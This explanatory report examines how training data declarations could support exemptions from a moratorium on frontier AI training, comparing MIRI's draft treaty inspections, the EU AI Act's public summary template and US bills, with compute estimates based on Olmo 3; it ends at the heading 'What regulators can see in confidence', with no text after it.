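# Training Data Summaries for AI Training Exempted from a Moratorium

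## What a training data summary is and why a moratorium might require one

A training data summary is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes the data the model learns from. A thorough one covers where the data came from, how much there is of each kind, how much of it other AI models generated, and what the developer removed before training. Developers who offer general-purpose models in the European Union already have to publish one under the EU's AI Act. A government that had banned training the most powerful models but wanted to exempt some projects could ask for a similar document to decide which ones to exempt.

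### Moratoriums and exemptions

A training run is the computation that uses data to adjust a model's parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A moratorium on frontier AI training is a temporary legal ban on runs that could produce models near or beyond the best that exist (the "frontier"). An exempted run is one that the ban would stop if it did not have special permission (an "exemption").

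Lawmakers must define which training runs the ban covers. The usual measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, in a run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would let a technical body authorise larger runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

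No such moratorium is in force as of December 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

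In the United States, at least, this had produced nothing binding by 2 December, when VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* of "no new laws, no real enforcement". Anthropic voluntarily delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Nobody has yet had to apply for an exemption, so the evidence on what an application should include about data comes from proposals, transparency laws with other aims, and machine learning research.

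### How a model learns from data

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that average about three quarters of an English word. Training starts with pre-training, by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. A full run repeats this for trillions of tokens. The data is whatever the developer can gather in bulk, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but does not reliably follow instructions.

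Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller amount of higher-quality data to build particular skills. The boundary between the stages starts to blur here, because mid-training can include instruction data. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), adding a small amount of it, for example 1% of the training samples, significantly reduces the instruction training the model needs later.

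Post-training covers everything after pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. The arithmetic is much the same as in pre-training, but the model now learns to predict the answer a helpful assistant would give. Preference tuning often comes next. Its data consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the better one.

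In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model receives a task, writes its own attempts, and gets a numerical reward for each. Training then makes the highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. The reward can come from a separate model that has learned to imitate human preferences or, in the more recent practice described in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), from simple rules that compare the output with a reference answer. The developer supplies the tasks and the means of grading, and the model generates the rest of the data during the run.

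Few developers publish how much data goes into each stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage of a family of language models, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds up the post-training portion. For the version with 7 billion parameters the amounts are these:

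| Stage | Main content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text from web crawls and other bulk sources, academic PDFs converted to plain text | 5.93 trillion |
| Mid-training | Code, mathematics and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning | 100 billion |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, many of them scientific papers | 50 billion |
| Post-training | Example answers, preference pairs, problems for reinforcement learning | about 45 billion (whole model family) |

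The pre-training text alone contains about 4.4 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 34,000 years to read it, so a summary is useful even to an official who has the right to see all the data.

Post-training matters even though it accounts for less than 1% of the tokens in the table. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, although more computing power in the initial training still helps. Some of those techniques involve no new data, such as letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Others do, as with Olmo 3. The institute made one variant that reasons at length before answering and another that replies directly, both from the same base models. A third, at the smaller size, went straight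 from the base model to reinforcement learning. A data summary that covered only pre-training would be identical for all three.

### What there is to describe

The domain mix is the share of training tokens that comes from each kind of content. Developers seldom train on their collections unchanged. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish the data pool, which is everything the developer has collected and cleaned, from the data mix, which is what the model trains on. Their pre-training pool held 9 trillion tokens and the mix about 6 trillion. Some documents in the pool are left out of the mix, and some of the best appear in it several times.

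A domain's share of the data pool can differ greatly from its share of the training run. Suppose a pool holds 1 trillion tokens, of which 10 billion (1%) are biology papers. The developer trains on the papers five times and draws 450 billion tokens from everything else. Biology then makes up 50 billion of the run's 500 billion tokens, or 10%. Both percentages are correct, but only the second describes what the model learned from, so anyone who asks for a domain mix has to specify which one to report.

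Synthetic data is training data that an AI model wrote. Developers use it to produce kinds of text that people rarely write down, such as long step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's reasoning variant includes synthetic examples of this kind. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model so that the new model gains some of its abilities. The two overlap but are not the same. A developer might have a small model reformat web pages into questions and answers to get tidier text, or train on a leading model's solutions to hard problems to reproduce its skill. An entry reading "synthetic, 5%" would fit either case, so a useful summary would also have to identify the model that wrote the data and describe its task.

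### Compute, and why it is not enough

Researchers estimate the size of a training run with a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A token used three times in training counts three times. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The rule fits pre-training best. It leaves out the computation used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which has to be added separately.

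The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.93 × 10¹²), or about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller run would be below MIRI's proposed limit and the larger one just over it.

An official can use the same formula to roughly check a developer's figures. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5.2 trillion tokens. If the developer lists only 2 trillion, there should be an explanation, such as a plan to train on the same text more than once.

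However, the formula does not depend on what the tokens are about. A model of protein sequences and a general-purpose assistant can take the same number of operations to train. This matters little under a flat ban, but it matters a great deal once a government exempts particular uses, because the government then has to distinguish the protein model from the assistant before either exists. A description of the data is among the few things a developer can offer at that stage. The need to distinguish models this early is the main reason to add a data requirement to a moratorium that otherwise works by counting FLOP.

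### Before training or at release

For an exemption, a data declaration is a statement in which a developer tells a regulator, before training, what data a run will use. The EU's public summary, which accompanies a model when it reaches the market, serves a different purpose, even if the two documents have the same headings.

The official or inspector who reads a declaration and decides on the exemption (the reviewer) can still refuse the training run or ask the developer to remove a source. By the time a model is released, it has already learned from the data, and if the developer lets anyone download the parameters, they cannot be recalled. A declaration can also be confidential, so it can include details that a company would not reveal to competitors and a frank list of hazardous sources that would be unsuitable for publication.

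The public summary has one real advantage over a declaration, because it can describe what happened. A declaration describes a plan, and plans for training data change. Ettinger and colleagues chose the mid-training mix for Olmo 3 by testing individual sources and then whole candidate mixes, keeping what worked. A regulator who wanted the final mix before any training would be asking for something the developer did not yet know. Reinforcement learning adds a harder problem. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) treats training as a combination of static data and generated data, and a developer can declare only the static data in advance. For the generated data, the developer can file at most the tasks, the grading method and the model that will generate the data. A declaration would therefore need updates during the run, or at least a rule about which changes require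 a new approval.

### The reviewer's three questions

A reviewer might use a data declaration to judge whether the data fits the permitted purpose, whether it contains dangerous knowledge, and how capable the model will be. These are the tests for each of the cases that follow, including MIRI's draft treaty (which would require developers to open all their training data to inspectors), the EU's template, and the laboratory experiments on data composition.

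Purpose looks like the easiest of the three. Suppose a company has an exemption for a model that summarises hospital records. If it declares mostly clinical notes and medical journals, the data fits the purpose. If half of the tokens are computer code, the reviewer has grounds to suspect that the company is training a general-purpose model under a medical label. But the company could fairly reply that a model has to learn ordinary language, and perhaps some general reasoning, before it can make sense of a doctor's notes, and that there is too little medical text to teach this on its own. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, and the reviewer would want experimental evidence of how much general data the narrow purpose needs.

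Dangerous knowledge here means information that could help someone cause mass harm, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Developers can try to filter out such material before training, which is called hazardous-content filtering. Excluding dangerous knowledge can conflict with choosing data that suits the model's purpose. For a model that helps to design vaccines, papers on how viruses infect cells are the right data, and some of them may also be the most hazardous documents in the collection. An entry such as "biology papers, 3%" cannot show whether the collection contains dangerous knowledge, since the hazard may lie in a few hundred papers out of millions.

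The hardest question is how capable the trained model will be. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the finished system's capabilities, but they use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. They also expect compute to become a worse guide over time, as better algorithms and data produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Information about the data might improve the estimate, particularly how much mathematics and code it contains and whether it includes outputs from a stronger model, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

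Training data also affects how a reviewer should interpret the test scores a developer submits, whether for an earlier model or a partly trained one. When a benchmark's questions appear in the training data, the score partly measures memory. Ettinger and colleagues point to research in which this contamination made meaningless rewards work as well as correct ones in reinforcement learning. In a milder case, one of the open models examined in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* had post-training data that included synthetic questions its developers derived from the training portion of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. That is legitimate practice material, but a reviewer who did not know about it could take a good GSM8K score as evidence of broader mathematical ability than the model has.

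## A draft treaty that demands all the training data

Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would examine the training data itself before a large run could start. Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025 and acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist. The United States and China would lead the agreement and initially make up its Executive Council, and other countries could join. The Coalition Technical Body, an international agency, would coordinate the checking. The rules on training are in Article IV.

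### Which runs need approval

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

"Post-training" here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, which is broader than the usual meaning. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025. Many of these are freely downloadable and can't be recalled, but a treaty can still stop people from making large changes to them. The limit leaves plenty of room for ordinary fine-tuning. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so 10²³ FLOP would train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 520 billion more tokens, over eleven times what the whole Olmo 3 family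 used for post-training.

The notes on Article IV explain the other two numbers. The ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues do not expect models below the limit to be dangerous with current algorithms, and they want a margin in case the algorithms improve. The monitoring threshold, 10²² FLOP, takes about a week to reach on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross it by accident, but a university could. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and a lab using such a cluster continuously could complete about 50 reportable runs a year.

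### The report and the inspection

A government must report every run above 10²² FLOP in its jurisdiction before the run starts. The report has to include "all training code, all training data" and an estimate of the FLOP. The inspection and monitoring work as follows:

1. The agency's staff examine the data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure system that the agency has approved. A log records their access, and safeguards protect the data against copying. If the staff cannot see enough, the agency may refuse the run for that reason alone.
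2. Inspectors for the United States and China, physically present at the facility, check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist.
3. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or require changes.
4. During training, the agency can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). It can pause the run if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour.

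The agency also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. These could include changes to the data mix, depending on what counts as small. Article IV has no separate rule for data that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

Article IV does not require the developer to describe the data. A company could apparently comply by giving access to a directory of several million unlabelled files. But the agency "may request any additional documentation relating to the training run", so it could ask for a data declaration without amending the treaty.

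Scher and colleagues write little about what the inspectors should look for. In their notes on Article XIII, which covers reviews of trained models, they suggest examining the data to check that nobody is training a model for specifically dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research. They also mention testing for unexpected behaviour.

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the text, *Article IV*. This version requires only the code and the FLOP estimate in the report, although inspectors still get supervised access to all the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes, but excessive delay can be appealed.

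### The carve-outs

Article IV(4) allows the agency to authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. Either the United States or China can veto an exception. Some exceptions would exempt runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the moratorium, under the agency's oversight. Others would only create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer of a tumour-detection model, for example, could expect permission unless the agency had a reason to refuse.

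An exemption does not appear to remove the duty to open the data. The November 2025 draft applies that duty to any run above 10²² FLOP, with no upper limit. The website version requires reports only for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and places larger exempted runs under "oversight" without specifying what that involves.

The weak point is the test for granting an exemption, because "deemed safe" gives the applicant and the agency little guidance. Article VIII, on research, comes closer to a usable criterion by permitting work on specific applications as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Before training, the data is one of the few sources of evidence on whether a project meets that criterion. Suppose a company requests 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a driving model. The request is plausible if nearly all the data is video and sensor recordings from cars, but if a large part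 is web text and computer code, the company would need to explain why a driving model needs it.

The agency could do harm by being either too strict or too generous. Article II treats unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which can lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. But if the agency is too generous, it could exempt a general-purpose model.

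Article IV(4) also appears to have a gap, since it mentions runs above the 10²⁴ limit but not post-training above 10²³. A company that wants a medical model may well prefer adapting an existing general model to training one from scratch, and it is unclear whether the agency could exempt a large project of this kind.

### Why data preparation counts as a restricted method

Article II defines the "methods used to create frontier models" to include model architectures, training algorithms, data curation (choosing and cleaning the data) and data generation. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the whitelist, so a new way of selecting or synthesising text would need the agency's approval, just as a new algorithm would.

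The draft does not separately justify including data, but its argument for restricting algorithms also applies to data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a capability that had previously required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better data also raises capability at a given scale, so if a treaty restricted algorithms but not data preparation, developers would have a strong incentive to focus on improving their data.

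The whitelist is hard to enforce for data because inspectors check it against the training code, and much of the work on data happens before that code runs. For example, one program scores web pages for quality, a model rewrites some of them as exercises, and the training code then reads the finished files. An inspector could read all of the training code without learning how the files were made. To apply the whitelist to data, the agency would also need the preparation code, or at least an account of each step.

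### How much data inspectors would face

A common rule of thumb for using a compute budget efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the compute formula, it gives the size of the largest run that the draft allows without an exemption. Let *N* be the number of parameters:

compute = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

10²⁴ = 120*N*², so *N* ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁰

The model has about 91 billion parameters and trains on 20 times as many tokens, or 1.8 trillion. The amount could easily be larger, since many developers train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to use. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used 5.5 trillion tokens for about the same compute. Even at the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, the same ratio gives a model with 9 billion parameters trained on about 180 billion tokens.

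A dataset of 1.8 trillion tokens contains about 1.4 trillion words. If 100 inspectors each read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, they would read 360 million words in 30 days, or roughly one word in every 3,800.

Inspectors would use software to examine the data. At about four characters per token, the whole collection takes up around 7 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. A computer reading one gigabyte per second could scan it in about two hours. Inspectors could search for the names of dangerous pathogens, look for known datasets, or sort documents by subject with a classifier (a small model that assigns labels).

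But a search finds only what somebody thought to search for, and the files lack some of what a reviewer needs. A page of worked mathematics may not show whether a person or a model wrote it, let alone which model. The files do not show what the developer removed or why, and they may not show how often the run will repeat each document, although the training code should. The developer knows these things, and the simplest way to learn them is to require a written answer. So a reviewer with access to every file would still find a data declaration useful, as a guide to the collection and a record of its history.

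### Full access or a summary

The argument for full access starts from distrust of summaries. A developer writing its own summary could omit a source or describe the outputs of a rival's model as "licensed educational text", and a reviewer who saw only the summary would be unlikely to notice. Even an honest summary can give percentages that don't reveal a few hazardous papers. Scher and colleagues assume that governments will suspect each other of cheating, and such governments would put little trust in a company's description of its own data.

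Full access is also useful after the run has started. If a checkpoint is unexpectedly good at designing viruses, inspectors can search the data for the cause. A summary written several months earlier might not mention the cause, because nobody knew then that it would matter.

However, the data may contain things that outsiders should not see. Scher and colleagues themselves list personal information, health records, classified material, trade secrets and banking data. As safeguards, they propose supervision, access logs, protection against copying and a rule that inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. These measures are suited to preventing bulk theft, which is a real threat when the entire collection fits on one drive.

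They do much less about what an inspector can remember. Someone who spends two weeks with a company's training data might leave knowing which sources it pays for and how much mathematics it uses, without copying any files. The draft's definitions count this as knowledge of how to create frontier models.

The problem is worse when the inspector works for a rival state. Article X(4) requires the agency to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. This appears to conflict with the ban on duplicating training data. The two rules are compatible if data viewed on site does not count as information received, but the draft leaves this unclear. *If Anyone Builds It* has a stricter rule, under which the agency shares nothing about a declared run unless it finds a violation. The draft would also require a French or Indian developer to open its data to American and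 Chinese inspectors, while France and India would get no inspectors of their own at American or Chinese facilities under Article IV.

Supporters of the draft can reasonably reply that, at least for general-purpose models, a rival's data recipe is worth less when the treaty caps the size of everyone's runs and limits everyone to approved techniques. This reply is weaker for exempted runs. If a company trains a medical model on patient records and unpublished trial results, that data may be its most valuable asset, and a competitor with its own exemption could use what it learned about the data.

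Secure hardware might eventually ease the conflict. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's sensitive data. They propose it for testing finished models, but the same approach could let an inspector's program search a data collection and report only the counts. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Article IV relies on physical access, which they note can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

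On balance, the secrecy objections justify limiting how much raw data inspectors read, but not relying on the developer's word. The developer could first submit a declaration, which inspectors would use to find the parts of the data that matter. They could then test the declaration by sampling the data or re-running parts of the training, and would have the right to see everything if they needed to.

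### What other proposals ask for

Few other proposals for restricting AI development cover data in this much detail. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, focuses on risk thresholds, regulations, types of agreement and five related processes, including auditing and verification. Reporting on training data is not one of its main topics.

The nearest American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 100 times MIRI's ceiling. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy the materials it needs for an evaluation programme, and these may include the training data, the code and the model's parameters. Anyone who refused could not deploy the system and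 would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Like Article IV, the bill would give officials access to the data itself, but developers would have to provide it only when asked.

The bigger difference is that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires disclosure only before deployment, which is too late for an exemption from a moratorium. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a largely favourable commentary, criticises the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use.

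Other American proposals aim to inform people outside government. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, by Blumenthal and Hawley, calls for developers to disclose "essential information about the training data" to users and to companies that deploy their systems. It also calls for independent researchers to get the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, set requirements for public information about training data and algorithms. Such public disclosure is more like the EU's summary than an inspection.

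Amodei's outline for legislation instead calls for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company and have access similar to an employee's. None of its five principles is specifically about training data, but if the evaluators' access extended to the teams that prepare the data, they could ask those teams directly what a planned run would use.

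## The EU's public template and confidential documentation

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models describe their training data in two documents: a public summary that follows a fixed template, and more detailed technical documentation that regulators see only if they ask. Both are useful precedents, although the EU did not design them for deciding which training runs to allow. European officials have already had to turn a general demand to describe the data into specific boxes for developers to fill in, and to decide which details companies may keep confidential.

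### Which models need a summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of free and open-source models must publish a summary too.

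The duty applies only to models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since that is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Both sizes of Olmo 3 would meet both conditions. Narrow models are exempt even above the compute threshold. The guidelines' examples include models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, play chess or simulate the weather.

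A moratorium would need a different rule from the EU's, because narrow models are the most likely to get an exemption. The developer of a tumour-detection model that takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train could apply for an exemption under MIRI's draft treaty, but EU law would probably not require a summary of its training data. A reviewer would want that data to confirm that the model is narrow. In one of its own examples, the European Commission treats training on a broad range of text as a further sign that a model is general-purpose.

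### What the summary is for

The template, dated 24 July 2025, is an annex to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its main purpose is to help people exercise their rights. Authors and publishers can find out whether a developer used their work, and members of the public can learn whether their personal data went into a model. The notice also mentions companies that build on a model and want to know how diverse its data is, researchers who study a model's limitations and possible harms, and firms that want to know whether someone distilled their models. The research purpose comes closest to safety, but the notice does not list dangerous capabilities as a concern.

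Protecting trade secrets is a reason to disclose less. Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The Commission therefore decided to require specifics only where somebody needs them to exercise a right under EU law, which makes the template uneven. A developer must give a good deal of information about scraped websites, whose owners may not know that anyone copied them, but can give almost none about licensed data, because the rights holder signed the contract and already knows.

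### The amount and type of data

The developer first identifies itself and the model, and names any existing model that it modified to make the new one. It then ticks a size band for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
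| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000. It includes both Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pre-training tokens and the 180 billion tokens that an efficient run at MIRI's monitoring threshold would use. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the compute formula gives 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the bottom of the band and 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the top. The lower figure is far below MIRI's monitoring threshold and the higher one is nearly twice the proposed limit, so a reviewer could not use the band to check a developer's compute estimate.

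The bands describe the data after cleaning but before training. The instructions do not specify whether a document used five times in training counts once or five times. Developers may exclude "dynamic datasets" from the estimate. The template does not define this term, which could plausibly cover data that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

Next to each band, the developer gives a general description of the content, such as fiction, scientific text, press articles, legal documents, social media comments or source code. Other boxes cover the languages in the data, the date of the newest material and whether the model keeps learning from new data after that date. None of these boxes requires a percentage, and under paragraph 22 of the notice, developers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". A summary can therefore show that a model was trained on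 source code without showing whether code made up 1% of the training data or half.

### Public and private datasets

For ready-made public datasets, such as snapshots of Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), the developer must name and link to each large one. A dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same kind that the developer used, so at most 33 datasets of each kind can qualify. Developers cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a dataset into pieces. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

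The 3% threshold is a share of the public datasets alone, which has odd effects. If a developer uses 6 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 180 billion, so it doesn't have to name a 50-billion-token collection of biology papers. If another developer combines 100 billion tokens of public text with 5 trillion from private sources, its threshold is only 3 billion, so it would have to name public datasets that make up less than a thousandth of its training text.

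A dataset's name can also hide how selectively a developer used it. A filtered version of a dataset does not count as a new one, and a developer that uses part of a collection need only indicate its general approach to choosing that part. A company could take only the chemistry pages from Common Crawl and still list the data as Common Crawl. How much a reviewer learned would depend on how frankly the company described its selection.

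Developers have to disclose the least about datasets they license commercially from rights holders. They answer yes or no and tick the kinds of data, such as text or images. A company that licensed a publisher's entire virology archive could comply by ticking "yes" and "text". This doesn't harm the publisher, which knows what it licensed, but it omits the subject matter, which a safety reviewer would want to know.

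For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, the developer lists the main ones if their use is publicly known. It describes the rest in general terms, including whether they contain personal data, copyrighted material or synthetic data.

### Scraped websites

Developers that collect web pages themselves have to name their crawlers, the programs that fetch the pages, and describe how the crawlers treat paywalls, password-protected sites and websites' instructions for automated visitors. They also have to give the collection period and the types of site, such as news, forums or government portals.

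The most specific requirement in the template is a list of domain names, such as "example.com". The developer ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer does not have to report the amount taken from each domain, so a site that supplied a billion tokens can appear next to one that supplied a million.

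The list is more useful to a newspaper looking up its own name than to someone looking for hazardous material, which may come from small specialist sites. A start-up that scrapes 1,000 scientific websites for a biology model has to list only 50, and a site with a few dangerous laboratory protocols could easily be among the other 950. The European Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains from rights holders and others with a legitimate interest, but this is voluntary.

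The requirement also depends on who did the scraping. A company that runs its own crawler has to publish the list, but one that downloads the same pages from Common Crawl reports a public dataset and gives only its name and a link. A reviewer could look up which websites the archive contains, but not which of them the developer kept after filtering.

### User data and synthetic data

In the section on user data, developers state whether they trained on people's conversations with their AI models and whether they trained on data from their other products, such as an email service or a social network. If so, they describe the products and tick the kinds of data. The section leaves out customer data that a developer uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. That may be reasonable for a public summary, but an exempted medical model could depend mostly on such data.

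The synthetic data section covers training directly on the outputs of another AI model, including distillation and feedback from an AI model during reinforcement learning. The developer must name every general-purpose model on the market that generated the data, and link to its summary if there is one. This partly helps distinguish a small model used to tidy text from a leading model whose skills were passed on to the new one. If developers fill in the section properly, a reviewer could also follow the links from a new model to the model it was trained on, and then to that model's own sources.

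The developer must also provide information about models that are not on the market, including its own. Where necessary, this includes a general description of their training data. Otherwise, a company could train a private model on data it did not want to disclose, use that model to generate a new dataset, and report only the new dataset.

The template does not require providers to disclose how much synthetic data they used or what task the generating model performed. Its definition of synthetic data also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data, such as by writing captions for images. Rewriting web pages as exercises could count as either enrichment or synthetic data generation. The definition refers to the outputs of "another" model, so it appears to exclude the attempts that a model writes during its own reinforcement learning when a simple rule grades them.

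The last section on sources covers any remaining data, such as scanned books and datasets that people labelled for the developer. According to the notice, the summary as a whole should cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It does not have to break the data down by stage, so a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a dataset of mathematics problems was a small part of pre-training or a central part of post-training.

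### What the developer removed

The template's final part is about data processing and mostly concerns copyright. The developer describes how it identified and respected rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining.

In Section 3.2 of the template, the developer describes in general terms the measures it used to keep illegal content out of the training data or remove it, such as lists of blocked sites, keyword searches and classifiers. Such content includes child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. The developer does not have to give the keywords, the classifier's error rate or the number of documents it removed.

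Section 3.2's limit to illegal content matters more to a reviewer than its lack of detail. A published paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible is normally legal, so the section doesn't require a developer to say whether it removed all such papers or kept them all. Developers could describe hazardous-content filtering in an optional box for other information, but that box is meant for measures that affect people's rights under EU law.

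Section 3.2 also expressly leaves out data selection, "for example to increase the capability of the model". Developers put much of their effort into this kind of selection, as with the tests of candidate data mixes for Olmo 3. The European Commission considers exactly how a company curates its data to be commercially sensitive. Leaving out this information makes sense in a public document, but is poorly suited to a confidential declaration to a regulator who is trying to predict capability.

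### When the summary is due

A developer must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, which means after the main training. This is early enough for a newspaper looking for its own articles, but the reviewer of an exempted run would need the information sooner. A developer that trains the model further must update the summary every six months, or earlier if the new data materially changes its content. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary.

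Some models may never reach the market because their developers use them only internally. *Recital 97*, another of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains an exception for a developer's own model if it is used for purely internal processes. Those processes must not be essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights.

The exception does not extend to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this category. The European Commission reads the recital the same way in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). But recitals only help to interpret a law, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the Act's application to internal use an open question. The strongest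 obstacle may be another exception, for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company could try to claim it for a model used only to help build the next one, although regulators might well disagree.

Even if the Act applies, a summary due at release can come long after a model is first used. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

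The EU does require one filing that can come before training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before they start the main pre-training run. If they expect to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification must include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it, but it does not have to include anything about the data.

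A developer can dispute the systemic-risk label in its notification to the Commission by arguing that its model will not match the most advanced models despite the compute used to train it. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the guidelines "strongly" advise it to submit any other information that bears on capability, including the number of training examples and the techniques for curating and processing the data. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

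This procedure is the closest EU law has to an application for an exemption. A developer asks for lighter treatment on the grounds that a large run will produce a less capable model than its size suggests, and offers information about the data as evidence. But this evidence is only recommended, and the developer can train the model whatever the Commission decides. If the Commission refuses the request, the systemic-risk rules continue to apply.

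### What regulators can see in confidence

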